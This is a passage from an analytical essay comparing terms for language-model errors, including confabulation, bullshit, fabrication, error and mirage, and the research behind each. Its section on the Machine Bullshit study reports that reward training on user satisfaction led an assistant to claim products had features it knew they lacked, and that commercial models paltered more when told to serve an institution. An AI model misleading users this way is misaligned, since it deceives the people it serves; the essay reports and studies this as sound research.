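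The grouping step can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these as different meanings, because the year alone does not imply the exact date. It therefore wrongly flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the method rates a random correct answer as more reliable than a random wrong one. Entropy without the grouping step scored 0.691. The models were small by today's standards, and the test counted every wrong answer, including the consistent errors that the definition of confabulation excludes. The test therefore shows that the method detects errors in general, and only indirectly that many of them were arbitrary.

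Semantic entropy also applies to the question rather than to a single answer, so in the sotorasib example, the six correct answers get the same 0.67 as the four wrong ones. The measure is useful as a warning, but someone still has to look up the drug to find out which answers are confabulations.

### Wrong answers that nothing corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, gave "confabulation" nearly the opposite meaning. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, but without adding hints. If any attempt produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If every attempt is wrong and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation.

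The two definitions give different results for the same drug. In each of these invented cases the model's first answer is "G12D", and it never expresses doubt:

| What the model answers when asked again | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes "G12C", sometimes "G12D" | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| "G12D" every time, however the question is put | Consistent error, not a confabulation | Confabulation |
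| A different wrong target each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |

In the second case the semantic entropy is zero, so a detector built for the 2024 definition would miss some of the clearest confabulations under the 2026 definition. The conflict is odd because Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers. The later paper does not cite the earlier one.

Both groups connect confabulation with missing knowledge, but they look for different signs of it. The 2024 group concludes that a model doesn't know the answer if it keeps changing it, while the 2026 group concludes that a model has the knowledge but uses it inconsistently if it ever answers correctly. The second inference is risky when a question has only a few plausible answers, since a model choosing at random between G12C and G12D would be right about half the time. The 2026 label also depends on how many rephrasings the researchers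 try, because one more can change a confabulation into a semantic illusion but can't change a semantic illusion into a confabulation.

Other researchers use the word more loosely. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of whether models can spot scientific errors, describes confabulation as fluent, plausible text with subtle factual mistakes. It cites Sui's paper for this description, although the description doesn't include storytelling. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, a study of advice on medical sedation, rated 93.3% of answers as containing "minor" confabulations, including answers that were generally accurate but simplified or incomplete. Other papers, such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, still use the sense from 2024.

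Related borrowed terms have the same problem. In the nuclear medicine paper, an "illusion" can be a real lesion that the software has removed from a scan, and a "delusion" is a gross error such as an extra organ. Neither meaning closely resembles Kim's semantic illusions or Vannacci's delusional confabulations.

Computer scientists had used "confabulation" in other senses before chatbots. In 2005, Robert Hecht-Nielsen used it for a procedure that selects the concept most expected in a given context. By that definition, much of what a language model writes would be confabulation, whether true or false.

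### Still a symptom of a human mind

Sui and his co-authors accepted that "hallucination" and "confabulation" are both "anthropomorphizing analogies borrowed from psychiatry", and suggested that the errors may make models more like people than we would like to admit. Anyone who rejects all mental metaphors, as the philosophers Pantsar and Fabry do, will see little gain in replacing one psychiatric term with another.

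How much this matters depends on which parts of the clinical meaning readers apply to the model. The idea of a false account causes no difficulty, because a text can be false regardless of its source. The patient's failure to notice the mistake is more of a problem, because it suggests that the model believes what it says. The word can also suggest damage, since a confabulating patient once remembered normally, and so make a model's errors look like lapses in an otherwise working memory. Bown made a similar complaint about "hallucination", but the problem is somewhat less serious here because healthy people also confabulate in everyday remembering.

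A model that invents a legal citation is closer to "filling a gap" than to "seeing things", so "confabulation" is a modest improvement on "hallucination" for general readers who know the word. Most don't, and a writer who has to explain it could explain the error directly instead.

Researchers have less need of the metaphor because they define their terms. Calling the 2024 sense of "confabulation" "arbitrary error" and the 2026 sense "persistent error" would have avoided any reference to a patient and made the two senses easy to tell apart.

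## Bullshit as a replacement

"Hallucination" and "confabulation" both suggest that a model normally tries to get things right and sometimes fails. Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, rejected both words for this reason in their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*. The paper had more than 400,000 reads by the time Times Higher Education reported on it, a very large number for academic philosophy. The three also wrote the Scientific American essay against "hallucination".

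### The liar and the bullshitter

Harry Frankfurt gave the word its technical sense in *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a bestselling book in 2005. A liar has to pay attention to the truth, because he wants his listener to believe something else. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading may say whatever makes him sound prepared in a seminar. Some of it may happen to be true, but it is still bullshit, since he would have said it regardless.

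Frankfurt thought that the bullshitter deceives people, though not necessarily about the subject under discussion. He wrote that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", in a passage that appears in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post named after the paper. A student, for example, may pretend to be reporting on a book when he is really trying to make an impression.

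Hicks and colleagues used these two elements, indifference and a hidden purpose, to define two kinds of bullshit. "Soft bullshit" requires only indifference to truth. "Hard bullshit" also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's purpose. They defend the soft kind with Frankfurt's example of cigarette advertisements, which suggested that smokers are as brave as cowboys even though the advertisers were hardly pretending to believe it.

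### From design to indifference

Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit has six steps:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. A language model either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
4. If it has some, they follow from its design, and its makers designed it to produce convincing, human-like text rather than accurate text. So it does not intend to convey truths in this case either.
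5. A speaker that does not intend to convey truths is indifferent to them.
6. So everything the model produces is bullshit.

Hicks and colleagues apply the term "bullshit" to true outputs as well as false ones. They accept that true sentences are often the likely ones, so a model will be right more often than chance. But they argue that good human bullshit also contains some truth, which helps make it convincing.

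Step 5 is the weak point. Hicks and colleagues notice that a rock doesn't care about truth either, and that calling it a bullshitter would be absurd, but they answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful text and is designed in a way that makes the text persuasive. A speaking clock, the telephone service that reads out the time, also produces meaningful sentences and has no intentions. Steps 3 and 5 would make it a bullshitter, even though people rely on it for the correct time. The obvious way to exclude the clock is to say its makers designed it to be right. The argument then depends on step 4's claim about design, whether or not the model has intentions, and developers can change a design.

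The case for hard bullshit is more tentative. Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech. If that function counts as an intention, the program intends to pass for something with beliefs and aims of its own, and so misleads people about what it is doing. They admit that this argument depends on controversial views about minds. The argument also fits current chatbots poorly, since they usually say they are AI programs when asked.

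"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that even if the program intends nothing, a student who hands in its essay without caring whether it is accurate is bullshitting with the help of a "bullshit machine".

### Three reasons for changing the word

In Scientific American, Hicks and colleagues gave three reasons why the label matters. The first is that misleading terms give people a wrong idea of how the technology works, which they consider bad in itself.

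Their second reason is that a wrong idea of the technology affects how people treat it. They mention drivers who felt safer than they were because of the phrase "self-driving", and a Google employee who came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. They worry that "hallucinating" encourages people to see human features in a program, and think that "bullshit machine" helps prevent this. Finally, they argue that treating programs as agents may shift blame away from users and programmers, which would be serious if hospitals came to depend on such programs.

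The first reason gives "bullshit" some advantage, because it serves as a warning that a fluent answer is not evidence of knowledge. The other two support it less well. Bullshitting is something people do, whereas hallucinations happen to them, so "bullshitter" attributes more agency to a program than "hallucination" does, and people tend to blame agents. "Bullshit machine" is better in this respect because it implies that somebody built the program.

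### Whether a program can be indifferent

Several replies hold that indifference is itself a mental attitude. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* argues that only something able to regard the truth can disregard it. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an essay on a Springer Nature website, objects to applying Frankfurt's concept to a system that is not an agent. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan raised a similar objection in 2025. As the philosopher Wyatt summarises it in *Output first*, a talk on the debate, the human bullshitter doesn't care whether he is right but could care, and it is highly contentious whether a language model could.

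Hicks and colleagues can answer that by "indifferent" they mean only a lack of concern for the truth, which doesn't require a mind. But this makes the word a much weaker criticism. Calling a student indifferent is a criticism because he could have done the reading. Calling a program indifferent in this sense means only that it doesn't care, which is equally true of a spreadsheet.

In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a piece for Times Higher Education, Routledge (2025) objects that the argument for calling ChatGPT's output bullshit leaves out the bullshitter's motive. Frankfurt's concern was moral. He thought social institutions depend on respect for truth, and the bullshitter threatens this respect by pursuing some other purpose. Without such a purpose, Routledge argues, indifference to truth is harmless. People who rehearse a play or sing a song don't care whether the words are true, and nobody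 accuses them of bullshitting.

The comparison is a little unfair, because people ask chatbots for facts but don't take song lyrics as answers to their questions. A company may also have a motive, such as keeping its users satisfied, even when its program has none. Still, Routledge is right that soft bullshit leaves out what Frankfurt considered essential to the bullshitter.

*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) calls the critique "incoherent in its broader aims" and faults earlier replies, including *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (Tigard, 2025), for not fully meeting the argument on its own terms. That complaint is fair against anyone who merely denies that programs have attitudes, since the definition of soft bullshit already allows for programs without them.

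A defender could make the weaker claim that "bullshit" is a metaphor. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, deny that chatbots bullshit even metaphorically. On the theory they use, a metaphor explains an unfamiliar subject by matching it to a familiar one. It can fail because the two are too different, because nobody can say what corresponds to what, or because the supposedly familiar subject is unclear. They give "life is hell" as an example of the last failure, since many people understand life better than hell. "Bullshit" might fail in the same way, because philosophers disagree about what it means, even though everyone knows the word.

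### A word for everything a model writes

Gunkel and Coghlan also objected that a useful account of bullshit should apply to some of a model's outputs and not to others. Wyatt illustrates this with a case in which ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a theory of truth, none of which exists, and another in which Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Most people would call the list bullshit but not the review, whereas Hicks and colleagues' account commits them to calling both bullshit.

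They would probably see this as an advantage, because they want to warn people about the process behind every answer. But "bullshit" in this sense has the same drawback as Bown's claim that everything GPT does is a hallucination. It can't be the name for an error, so people would need a second word for that.

The philosopher Florian Cova instead defines bullshit by the quality of the output, as something that looks valuable at first but proves much less so on closer inspection. In an example that Wyatt adapts from him, a waiter in Nice describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and the customer gets sardines in oil. The description isn't exactly false, and an experienced diner might guess what it means.

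Wyatt proposes a simpler version of this account, in which an assertion is bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The invented articles meet this definition, but Claude's review doesn't. The definition also avoids the question of whether a program can be indifferent, since it concerns only what the program produces.

However, this sense of "bullshit" doesn't match what people now call hallucination. A true but irrelevant answer would be bullshit but not a hallucination. A reader of the summary that added China to a report on vaccine trials still learned that trials had begun, so the summary arguably furthered the reader's inquiry and was not bullshit, despite the unsupported detail.

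Routledge prefers narrower terms. He suggests "botsplaining" for a confident explanation with no basis and "botlicking" for excessive flattery. These words are as informal as "bullshit", but a reader could apply them to some answers and not others.

### Training for accuracy

The most damaging objection to step 4 concerns how developers train chatbots. Wyatt reports that Gunkel and Coghlan pointed out that models trained further for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Pantsar and Fabry likewise list factual accuracy among the aims of the training that turns a language model into ChatGPT, along with producing fluent language and avoiding harmful output. If they are right, step 4 is a better description of the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, than of the finished product.

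Routledge thinks even prediction has some connection with truth. The most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. He compares the model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find north. A reader commented below the article that a compass becomes erratic near the geographic pole. This improves the comparison, because a model also becomes unreliable where the patterns in its training text stop being a good guide to the facts.

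Hicks and colleagues reply that a model tracks truth only indirectly and incidentally. This is reasonable for a model trained only to predict text. It is less convincing when developers reward a model for correct answers to questions they can check, because they are then selecting for truth. But developers also train models on human approval, and raters may prefer a pleasant wrong answer to a correct one.

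### Signals of what a model knows

Hicks and colleagues wrote in Scientific American that there is little reason to think a model's outputs are connected to any internal representation. Researchers can test this by examining the numbers inside a model as it processes text.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many component patterns. Some patterns indicated whether the model recognised a person or thing named in the text. One might be active for an athlete or film the model could recall facts about, and another for one it didn't recognise.

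Ferrando and colleagues found these patterns in a base model, which had not yet been trained to hold conversations, and showed that the same patterns influenced whether the chat version refused to answer. They concluded that chat training had probably repurposed an existing mechanism. The patterns also disrupted components that normally carry facts about a named thing to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next token.

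This is good evidence against the claim in Scientific American. It is weaker evidence about truth, because a model could recognise a famous footballer's name and still give the wrong birthplace. The finding also doesn't show that the model cares about being right, since Frankfurt's student might know which chapters he has skipped and talk about them anyway.

The signal's effect on refusals is therefore more relevant than its existence. If a model declines to answer because it doesn't recognise a name, a sign of its own ignorance has changed its output, which the student doesn't let happen. Models don't always use what they have learned, though. Kim and colleagues' "semantic illusions" are wrong answers to questions that the model answers correctly when someone rephrases them.

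### An index of indifference

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, and tries to measure how far a model's claims depend on what it appears to believe. It defines a model's belief as the probability the model gives to a statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question. It compares this probability with whether the model asserts or denies the statement when talking to a user.

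Their Bullshit Index is one minus the strength of the correlation between the two:

$$BI = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief for the statements the model asserts, $\mu_0$ is the average for those it denies, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it asserts.

Suppose that a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is about 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it does the reverse, the correlation is −0.99 but the index is still 0.01, because a liar's claims also depend on what he believes. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, the average belief is 0.5 in both groups, so the correlation is zero and the index is 1. These results match Frankfurt's distinction between lying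 and bullshitting. But the index cannot be calculated for a model that asserts everything, because there are no denials to average, even though a salesman who says yes to every question is a good example of a bullshitter.

In the main experiment, an assistant helped a user shop. The user could see only the prices, while the assistant also had information about each product's features. Across 3,600 scenarios, Liang and colleagues varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest of three products had the feature the user wanted, knew that it lacked the feature, or didn't know either way.

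They compared small Llama models from Meta before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. Here, the training rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b told the user that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
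| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Users were also more satisfied, and more than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, though not much more confused about it.

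This experiment is the best support for calling a model's output bullshit, but it counts against the argument that language models are indifferent to truth by design. Before the extra training, the model was more than seven times as likely to claim a feature when the product had it as when the product lacked it. If every language model were equally indifferent by design, the model's claims would have had little connection to the product's features for the training to weaken. The experiment suggests that indifference, meaning that a model's claims don't depend on its beliefs, comes in degrees and that developers can increase it by rewarding the wrong thing.

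The results don't show that training on human feedback always has this effect. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and a company that rewarded accuracy might get the opposite result. The measure of belief is also less internal than it sounds, since it comes from another answer by the same model. A high index shows that the model's answers in two settings don't agree, but not that the model believes one of them as a person does, or that it has stopped caring which is true.

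Hicks and colleagues' definition of soft bullshit requires only that a model lack concern for truth, so no experiment could settle whether a model produces it. A program that cares about nothing would meet the definition even if it never made a mistake. The evidence on internal signals therefore can't refute their claim, but readers also can't infer from the claim how reliable a model is. Hicks and colleagues nevertheless advise people to be wary of relying on any of its outputs, and that advice needs evidence about errors because it concerns reliability.

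### Misleading without stating a falsehood

Liang and colleagues also looked for four kinds of bullshit in models' answers:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language that adds no substance.
- Weasel words are vague phrases such as "many experts say".
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.
- Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead.

They tested several commercial and open models on 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant gave advice or recommended products. Instructing the assistant to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's generally increased all four. Unverified claims rose by about 26% for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This result suggests that whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can give it a truth-threatening motive, even if Routledge is right that chatbots have none of their own.

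These categories are hard to apply consistently. Another language model did the labelling, and Liang and colleagues compared its labels with the judgments of human participants. The labels matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases, but the participants barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Vague wording may also be appropriate in some cases, such as on political subjects, where the models used weasel words heavily but a careful person might hedge too.

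Paltering is the clearest example of a category that other names for model errors don't cover. An assistant palters when, for example, it says a fund "has demonstrated strong returns" but leaves out the high risks. The statement may be accurate, so it is not a hallucination in the Cambridge Dictionary's sense, and a clinician would not call it a confabulation. Before the training, paltering harmed users' choices in the shopping experiment about as much as unverified claims did. After the training, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four categories.

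## Plain words such as fabrication and error

Critics of "hallucination" proposed "confabulation", and critics of both words then proposed "bullshit". Pantsar and Fabry wanted to break this pattern. They argue against naming language model errors after human mental phenomena, and ask what any of these metaphors adds to descriptions such as "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong".

### How a metaphor can fail

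Their argument uses conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out in 1980. In this theory, a metaphor borrows from one subject, the source domain, to explain another, the target domain. ("Source" here does not mean the article that a model summarises.) A mapping pairs items in one domain with items in the other. When people talk about the mind as a machine, for example, the mapping pairs a machine's functions with mental capacities and its products with ideas. That is why listeners understand someone who says "I'm a little rusty today".

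A metaphor's mapping can be loose, and some items may have no counterpart. But a metaphor can still fail if its source domain is unclear, as in "life is hell", or if the two domains are too different. "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out the fact that a snake can kill. A metaphor can also fail because nobody knows a workable mapping. Mathematics may resemble poetry somehow, but Pantsar and Fabry know of no good account of what corresponds to what.

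They think "hallucination" fails in all three ways. The domains are too different because chatbots, as far as anyone knows, have no perceptual experiences. There is also no workable mapping, because people hallucinate while perceiving, whereas a chatbot produces language, which cognitive scientists treat as a kind of action. Finally, researchers disagree about what hallucinations are beyond a basic definition.

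The objection about mapping goes beyond the familiar argument because it would apply even to a machine that had experiences. It also helps to explain why "confabulation" seems a closer fit for an invented citation, since people confabulate when they talk. The complaint about unclear definitions is weak because Pantsar and Fabry accept that researchers share a working definition, and a metaphor seldom needs more. Their own example of a metaphor that works is "machine", which is also a vague term, covering both looms and pocket calculators.

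Pantsar and Fabry make the same complaint about the many definitions of "confabulation". Restricting the word to false memories would make it clear enough, but a chatbot has no personal past to remember. They also object that even calling a chatbot's output soft "bullshit" implies that the chatbot has an agenda, though this objection infers a lot from mere indifference to truth. Their case against hard bullshit is stronger. Hicks and colleagues defend that label by showing that people can describe ChatGPT as if it had intentions, but Pantsar and Fabry point out that this does not show it has them.

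One could reply that most people use these words casually, without any theory of the mind. Pantsar and Fabry answer that everyday concepts also vary from person to person, citing studies of how people understand "pain" and "lying". But if such variation were reason enough to reject a metaphor, we would have to reject almost all of them. They also worry that some listeners won't realise that "ChatGPT hallucinates" is a metaphor, although they would realise it about a thermostat that "wants" the room warmer. This worry is reasonable, but they offer no evidence about how readers understand "hallucinates".

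Pantsar and Fabry listed confabulating among the most popular metaphors in 2024, but dropped it from the abstract when *Synthese* published their paper in 2026, leaving only hallucinating and bullshitting.

### An invented article and a wrong year

Writers who give up mental metaphors must still choose among plain words, which differ in the errors they cover. A chatbot might cite a journal article that does not exist, for example, or name a real work but give the wrong year. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) includes an example close to both cases. Three popular models answered a question about the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year (2001).

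The difference between an error and a fabrication matters to anyone who has to correct a citation. A reader can probably still find a dissertation cited with the wrong year and correct the date, but an invented article can't be found, and any argument that relied on it has lost its support.

For *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki and her co-authors searched 14 databases and found 333 papers that defined "hallucination" or took a definition from elsewhere. They also collected alternative terms suggested by other researchers. The table applies some of the definitions to the two cases.

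| Term | Definition | Invented article | Wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion | A false response | Yes | Yes |
| Factual error | A statement that does not agree with reality, often unintentionally | Yes | Yes |
| Fact fabrication | Invented, inaccurate information that is absent from the training data | Yes | Only if the training data lacked the same wrong year |
| Fabrication (one of several definitions) | Text that is cogent but not necessarily true | Yes | Yes, and the right year too |
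| Mistakes, blunders, falsehoods | Answers made up when the data are insufficient | Yes | Only if the data were insufficient |
| Stochastic parroting | Repetition of training data or its patterns without understanding | Yes | Yes, and the right year too |
| Hasty generalisation | Too strong a claim from too little data | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Most of the definitions group the two cases together. "Fact fabrication" can separate them, but only by what the training data contained, which users cannot check. Maleki and her co-authors dismissed "confabulation" and "delusion" for their links with mental illness, and recommended fabrication, stochastic parroting and hasty generalisation. The last two are odd choices, because parroting describes how a model writes and so applies equally to a correct citation, and a model that invents an article is not really generalising.

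### Fabrication

"Fabrication" is the most popular of the plain words. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred it. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) defines it strictly, as the creation of sources, data, documents or testimonies that do not exist. The paper uses "hallucination" more broadly, for output that is inconsistent with the model's input, its cited sources or verifiable information. By these definitions, the invented article is both a fabrication and a hallucination, while the wrong year is only a hallucination.

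Baydili and colleagues could keep "fabrication" this narrow because they had a second word for everything else. If "fabrication" replaces "hallucination", it must either cover wrong years too or leave them without a name. *Machine Mirages* (2025) avoids this problem by limiting "hallucination" to content that does not exist and naming other errors separately. One of these is misattribution, which means crediting correct information to the wrong source. A reader who looks up a misattributed finding will find a real paper that does not contain it, which is a different problem from either of the two cases here.

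The usual objection to "fabrication" is that it implies a purpose. Morley, in *Fakery, Fallacy and Faults, but the AI is no Fraud*, points out that the word's Latin root refers to craftsmanship, and that people now use "fabricate" either for making something deliberately or as a polite word for dishonesty. She argues that neither sense fits a language model, which has no purpose and is neither honest nor dishonest. She had at first preferred "hallucination" because hallucinating is at least involuntary. Some commenters on NIST's guidance also thought that "fabrication" humanised the software.

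Lawyers treat a claim of fabricated evidence as a serious accusation, and scientists treat fabricating data as misconduct. Baydili and colleagues address this by stating that fabricated output does not imply deceptive intent. That works inside a paper, where readers see the definition, but it won't help someone who reads only a headline. "Nonexistent citation" describes the fault just as exactly without implying anything about how the citation came about. The phrase doesn't cover errors such as a wrong year, but a writer can name those just as directly.

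### Error

"Error" covers invented articles, wrong years and much else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats hallucinations as a special case of errors and shows mathematically that the usual training objectives would lead a model to produce errors even if its training data contained none.

How much else the word covers is clear from *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, which compared an AI system's reading of scientific papers with a reference that people had compiled by hand. It sorted the system's mistakes into seven kinds:

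1. misunderstanding the text
2. missing relevant data
3. inventing data and claiming that the source reported it
4. drawing a wrong inference, or failing to draw a right one
5. applying the instructions incorrectly
6. leaving part of the question unanswered
7. lacking access to the information needed for a correct answer

Only the third kind counted as hallucination. If all seven are called "errors", readers can't tell whether a system overlooked a result or made one up. A researcher would catch a made-up result by checking the entries against the papers, but would have to reread the papers to find a missing one.

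"Factual error" is narrower and seems close to what users complain about. *My AI is Lying to Me* examined 350 reports of hallucinations in reviews of mobile apps, and the largest category, at 38%, was factual incorrectness, which included wrong historical dates. A replacement that covered only invented things would miss many of these complaints. But "factual error" doesn't distinguish citing a nonexistent article from citing a real one with the wrong year. It also doesn't cover a true detail that a summary adds without support from its source, as with the Chinese vaccine trials if they had begun. Adding such a detail is a failure of faithfulness rather than factuality.

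Other phrases for error also have problems. The Inclusive Naming Initiative suggests "factual error", "incorrect assertion", "distortion" and "false positive". "False positive" already means a test result that wrongly indicates something is present, and a chatbot asked for a reading list isn't testing for anything. El Ganadi, in *The Illusion of Knowledge*, prefers "AI-induced error", which draws attention to the system rather than the individual output. The term's definition covers ungrounded as well as inaccurate output, so it would include the unsupported detail about China. But "AI-induced error" also sounds like a mistake a person makes after trusting a chatbot.

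Some people who want plain language object even to "error". Pantsar and Fabry note that software developers typically use "error" for a flaw in how a program was developed, and "bug" when it does not run as its programmers intended. They think it misleading to call a false answer an error, since the system's design allows it to be right most of the time but not always. They prefer "issue", another term from software development. "Issue" seems a worse choice, because it also covers problems such as slow replies. Other people also don't have to use "error" as developers do. People who find a wrong year in an encyclopaedia call it an error without implying that the process used to produce the book was badly designed.

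### Errors and irregularities

Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *‘AI lost the prompt!’*, instead divide false outputs by whether a user can make sense of them. They take the distinction from *On Certainty*, where Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that when people make a mistake, others can usually fit it in with what those people do know. If a friend suddenly believed that he had been living for years in a town where he had never lived, Wittgenstein would not have called that a mistake, because it conflicts with things that people have to take for granted before they can discuss who is right.

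Ariso and Bannister call this second kind of failure an irregularity. They argue that irregularities, unlike errors, violate the basic certainties on which meaningful language depends, so users cannot make sense of them. They set out criteria for terms that would cover both kinds of failure, but do not claim to settle which term is best.

A wrong year is clearly an error in this sense. An invented article is probably one too, because readers understand the citation and often believe it. The distinction therefore groups the two cases together, regardless of whether the cited work exists. It would separate both from odder outputs, such as ChatGPT's statement that 2.5 billion people live on Mars, which arguably conflicts with something everyone takes for granted.

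The distinction may be useful for studying how people react to chatbots, but it is a poor guide to which outputs are dangerous, because users are more likely to notice an irregularity than an error. A lawyer might file a made-up ruling attributed to a court in New York, but would notice one attributed to a court on Mars. The phrase in the title has a similar drawback, since a chatbot that answers a request for sources with a neatly formatted, nonexistent article has kept fairly close to the prompt. The idea is also still somewhat connected to psychiatry, because Wittgenstein described the friend's condition as a mental disturbance.

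### AI mirage

"AI mirage" is still a metaphor, but it comes from optics rather than psychology. Anna Mills, a college writing instructor, asked her followers on X for a word that implied neither conscious experience nor intent. As Morley recounts, the suggestions included "concoction", "debris", "phantasma" and Morley's own "jibbering". Mills then gave ChatGPT a longer list of requirements, including that the word be catchy and need no explanation, and it produced "data mirage".

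Mills and Nate Angell, who works in communications, described the next steps on a podcast from information labs. Mills scored more than 80 terms on each of her criteria and averaged the results. "Mirage" scored well, but she and Angell dropped "data" because it would lead people to think that the problem was in the data. They only later came to value how "mirage" centres on human judgment, which had not been one of the criteria.

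A mirage occurs when layers of warm and cool air bend light, so that a traveller sees what looks like water on a dry road. A camera would record it too. The mistake comes only when someone takes the sight for water, since neither the air nor the traveller's eyes are malfunctioning. Angell compares this to AI, which under certain conditions produces something an observer may find misleading. The comparison fits the way a language model repeatedly predicts and samples tokens. It also avoids the suggestion, which Mills dislikes in "hallucination", that the right treatment might cure the problem.

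The mirage metaphor suits an invented article better than a wrong year. Like the water in a mirage, the article seems real until the reader looks for it and finds nothing. When a citation gives the wrong year for a dissertation, the reader can still find the dissertation, but with a different date. "Mirage" could probably be extended to cover this error too, but then, like "fabrication", it would no longer distinguish an invented source from a real one with a wrong detail.

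Placing the illusion in the reader also causes a problem. An invented citation is false whether or not anyone believes it, and a librarian who spots it immediately still has a faulty output to report. People who object to "hallucination" because it excuses the manufacturer should find "mirage" worse, since a mirage occurs naturally and the only person left to blame is the one who sees it. Angell isn't very attached to the word, and said that asking whether "hallucination" is accurate matters more than which term people adopt.

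### Undesirable output

In June 2026, Bender and Inie published a much longer list of substitutes in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, a follow-up to their op-ed. They replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output", "model mistakes" with "model errors" and "goal" with "success condition". An "AI agent" becomes a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly for the sake of the acronym. Bender and Inie admit that some of the phrases are clunky, but they see no harm in a longer phrase if it makes people stop and consider what the software does.

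They count "mistakes" among the words that locate thinking in an algorithm, so they prefer "errors". Pantsar and Fabry use "mistakes" throughout and have doubts about "errors". Both pairs of critics want a word that doesn't imply a human mind, but they disagree about which of the two qualifies, though most readers probably hear no difference.

Bender and Inie choose "undesirable" because they hold that nothing in the system separates good outputs from bad ones, and that the difference exists only for the people who interpret them. But "undesirable output" is the broadest of the substitutes. It covers false statements, such as an invented article or a wrong year, as well as insults, garbled sentences and answers in the wrong language. It therefore merges three kinds of failure that Pantsar and Fabry distinguish: faulty language, false statements and offensive content.

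The word "undesirable" also misses some false statements. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, users became more satisfied as the assistant made more false claims about the products. People may also be pleased with an invented article until somebody looks it up. A writer could call the invented article undesirable even before then, because the user wanted a real one, but that would be using a longer word to mean "false".

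### What editors have done

In August 2026, a user of the social network Bluesky asked the Associated Press (AP), whose Stylebook many American newsrooms follow, to ban "hallucinate" from news about "AI fabrications". The user called the word "an inaccurate, industry-friendly term", according to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026). PetaPixel reported that AP seemed unlikely to change its position soon but was open to discussion and might return to the question.

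AP discourages some AI vocabulary. Talking Biz News reported that the Stylebook's expanded chapter on AI advises journalists to avoid "vibe coding", slang for writing software with AI tools, except in quotations. AP also told journalists to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems, a general rule that seems to apply to "hallucinate". Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, which announced this guidance, does not use the disputed word and refers instead to the models' "tendency to generate inaccurate responses".

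In September AP repeated the rule in a post on X, which began: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, collected the angry replies, several from people who work at AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make such confident metaphysical statements. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought it obvious that AI systems think and understand, given the mathematics they can do. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. He argued that people often use such language without meaning it literally, and that a style guide should distinguish between literal and nonliteral uses.

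Shevlin's argument is the relevant one for "hallucinate" because it defends the word as a figure of speech, whether or not machines have minds. Ball's argument does little to justify the word, since a system could think and understand without perceiving anything, and "hallucinate" would still be a strange verb for a mistake such as giving the wrong year.

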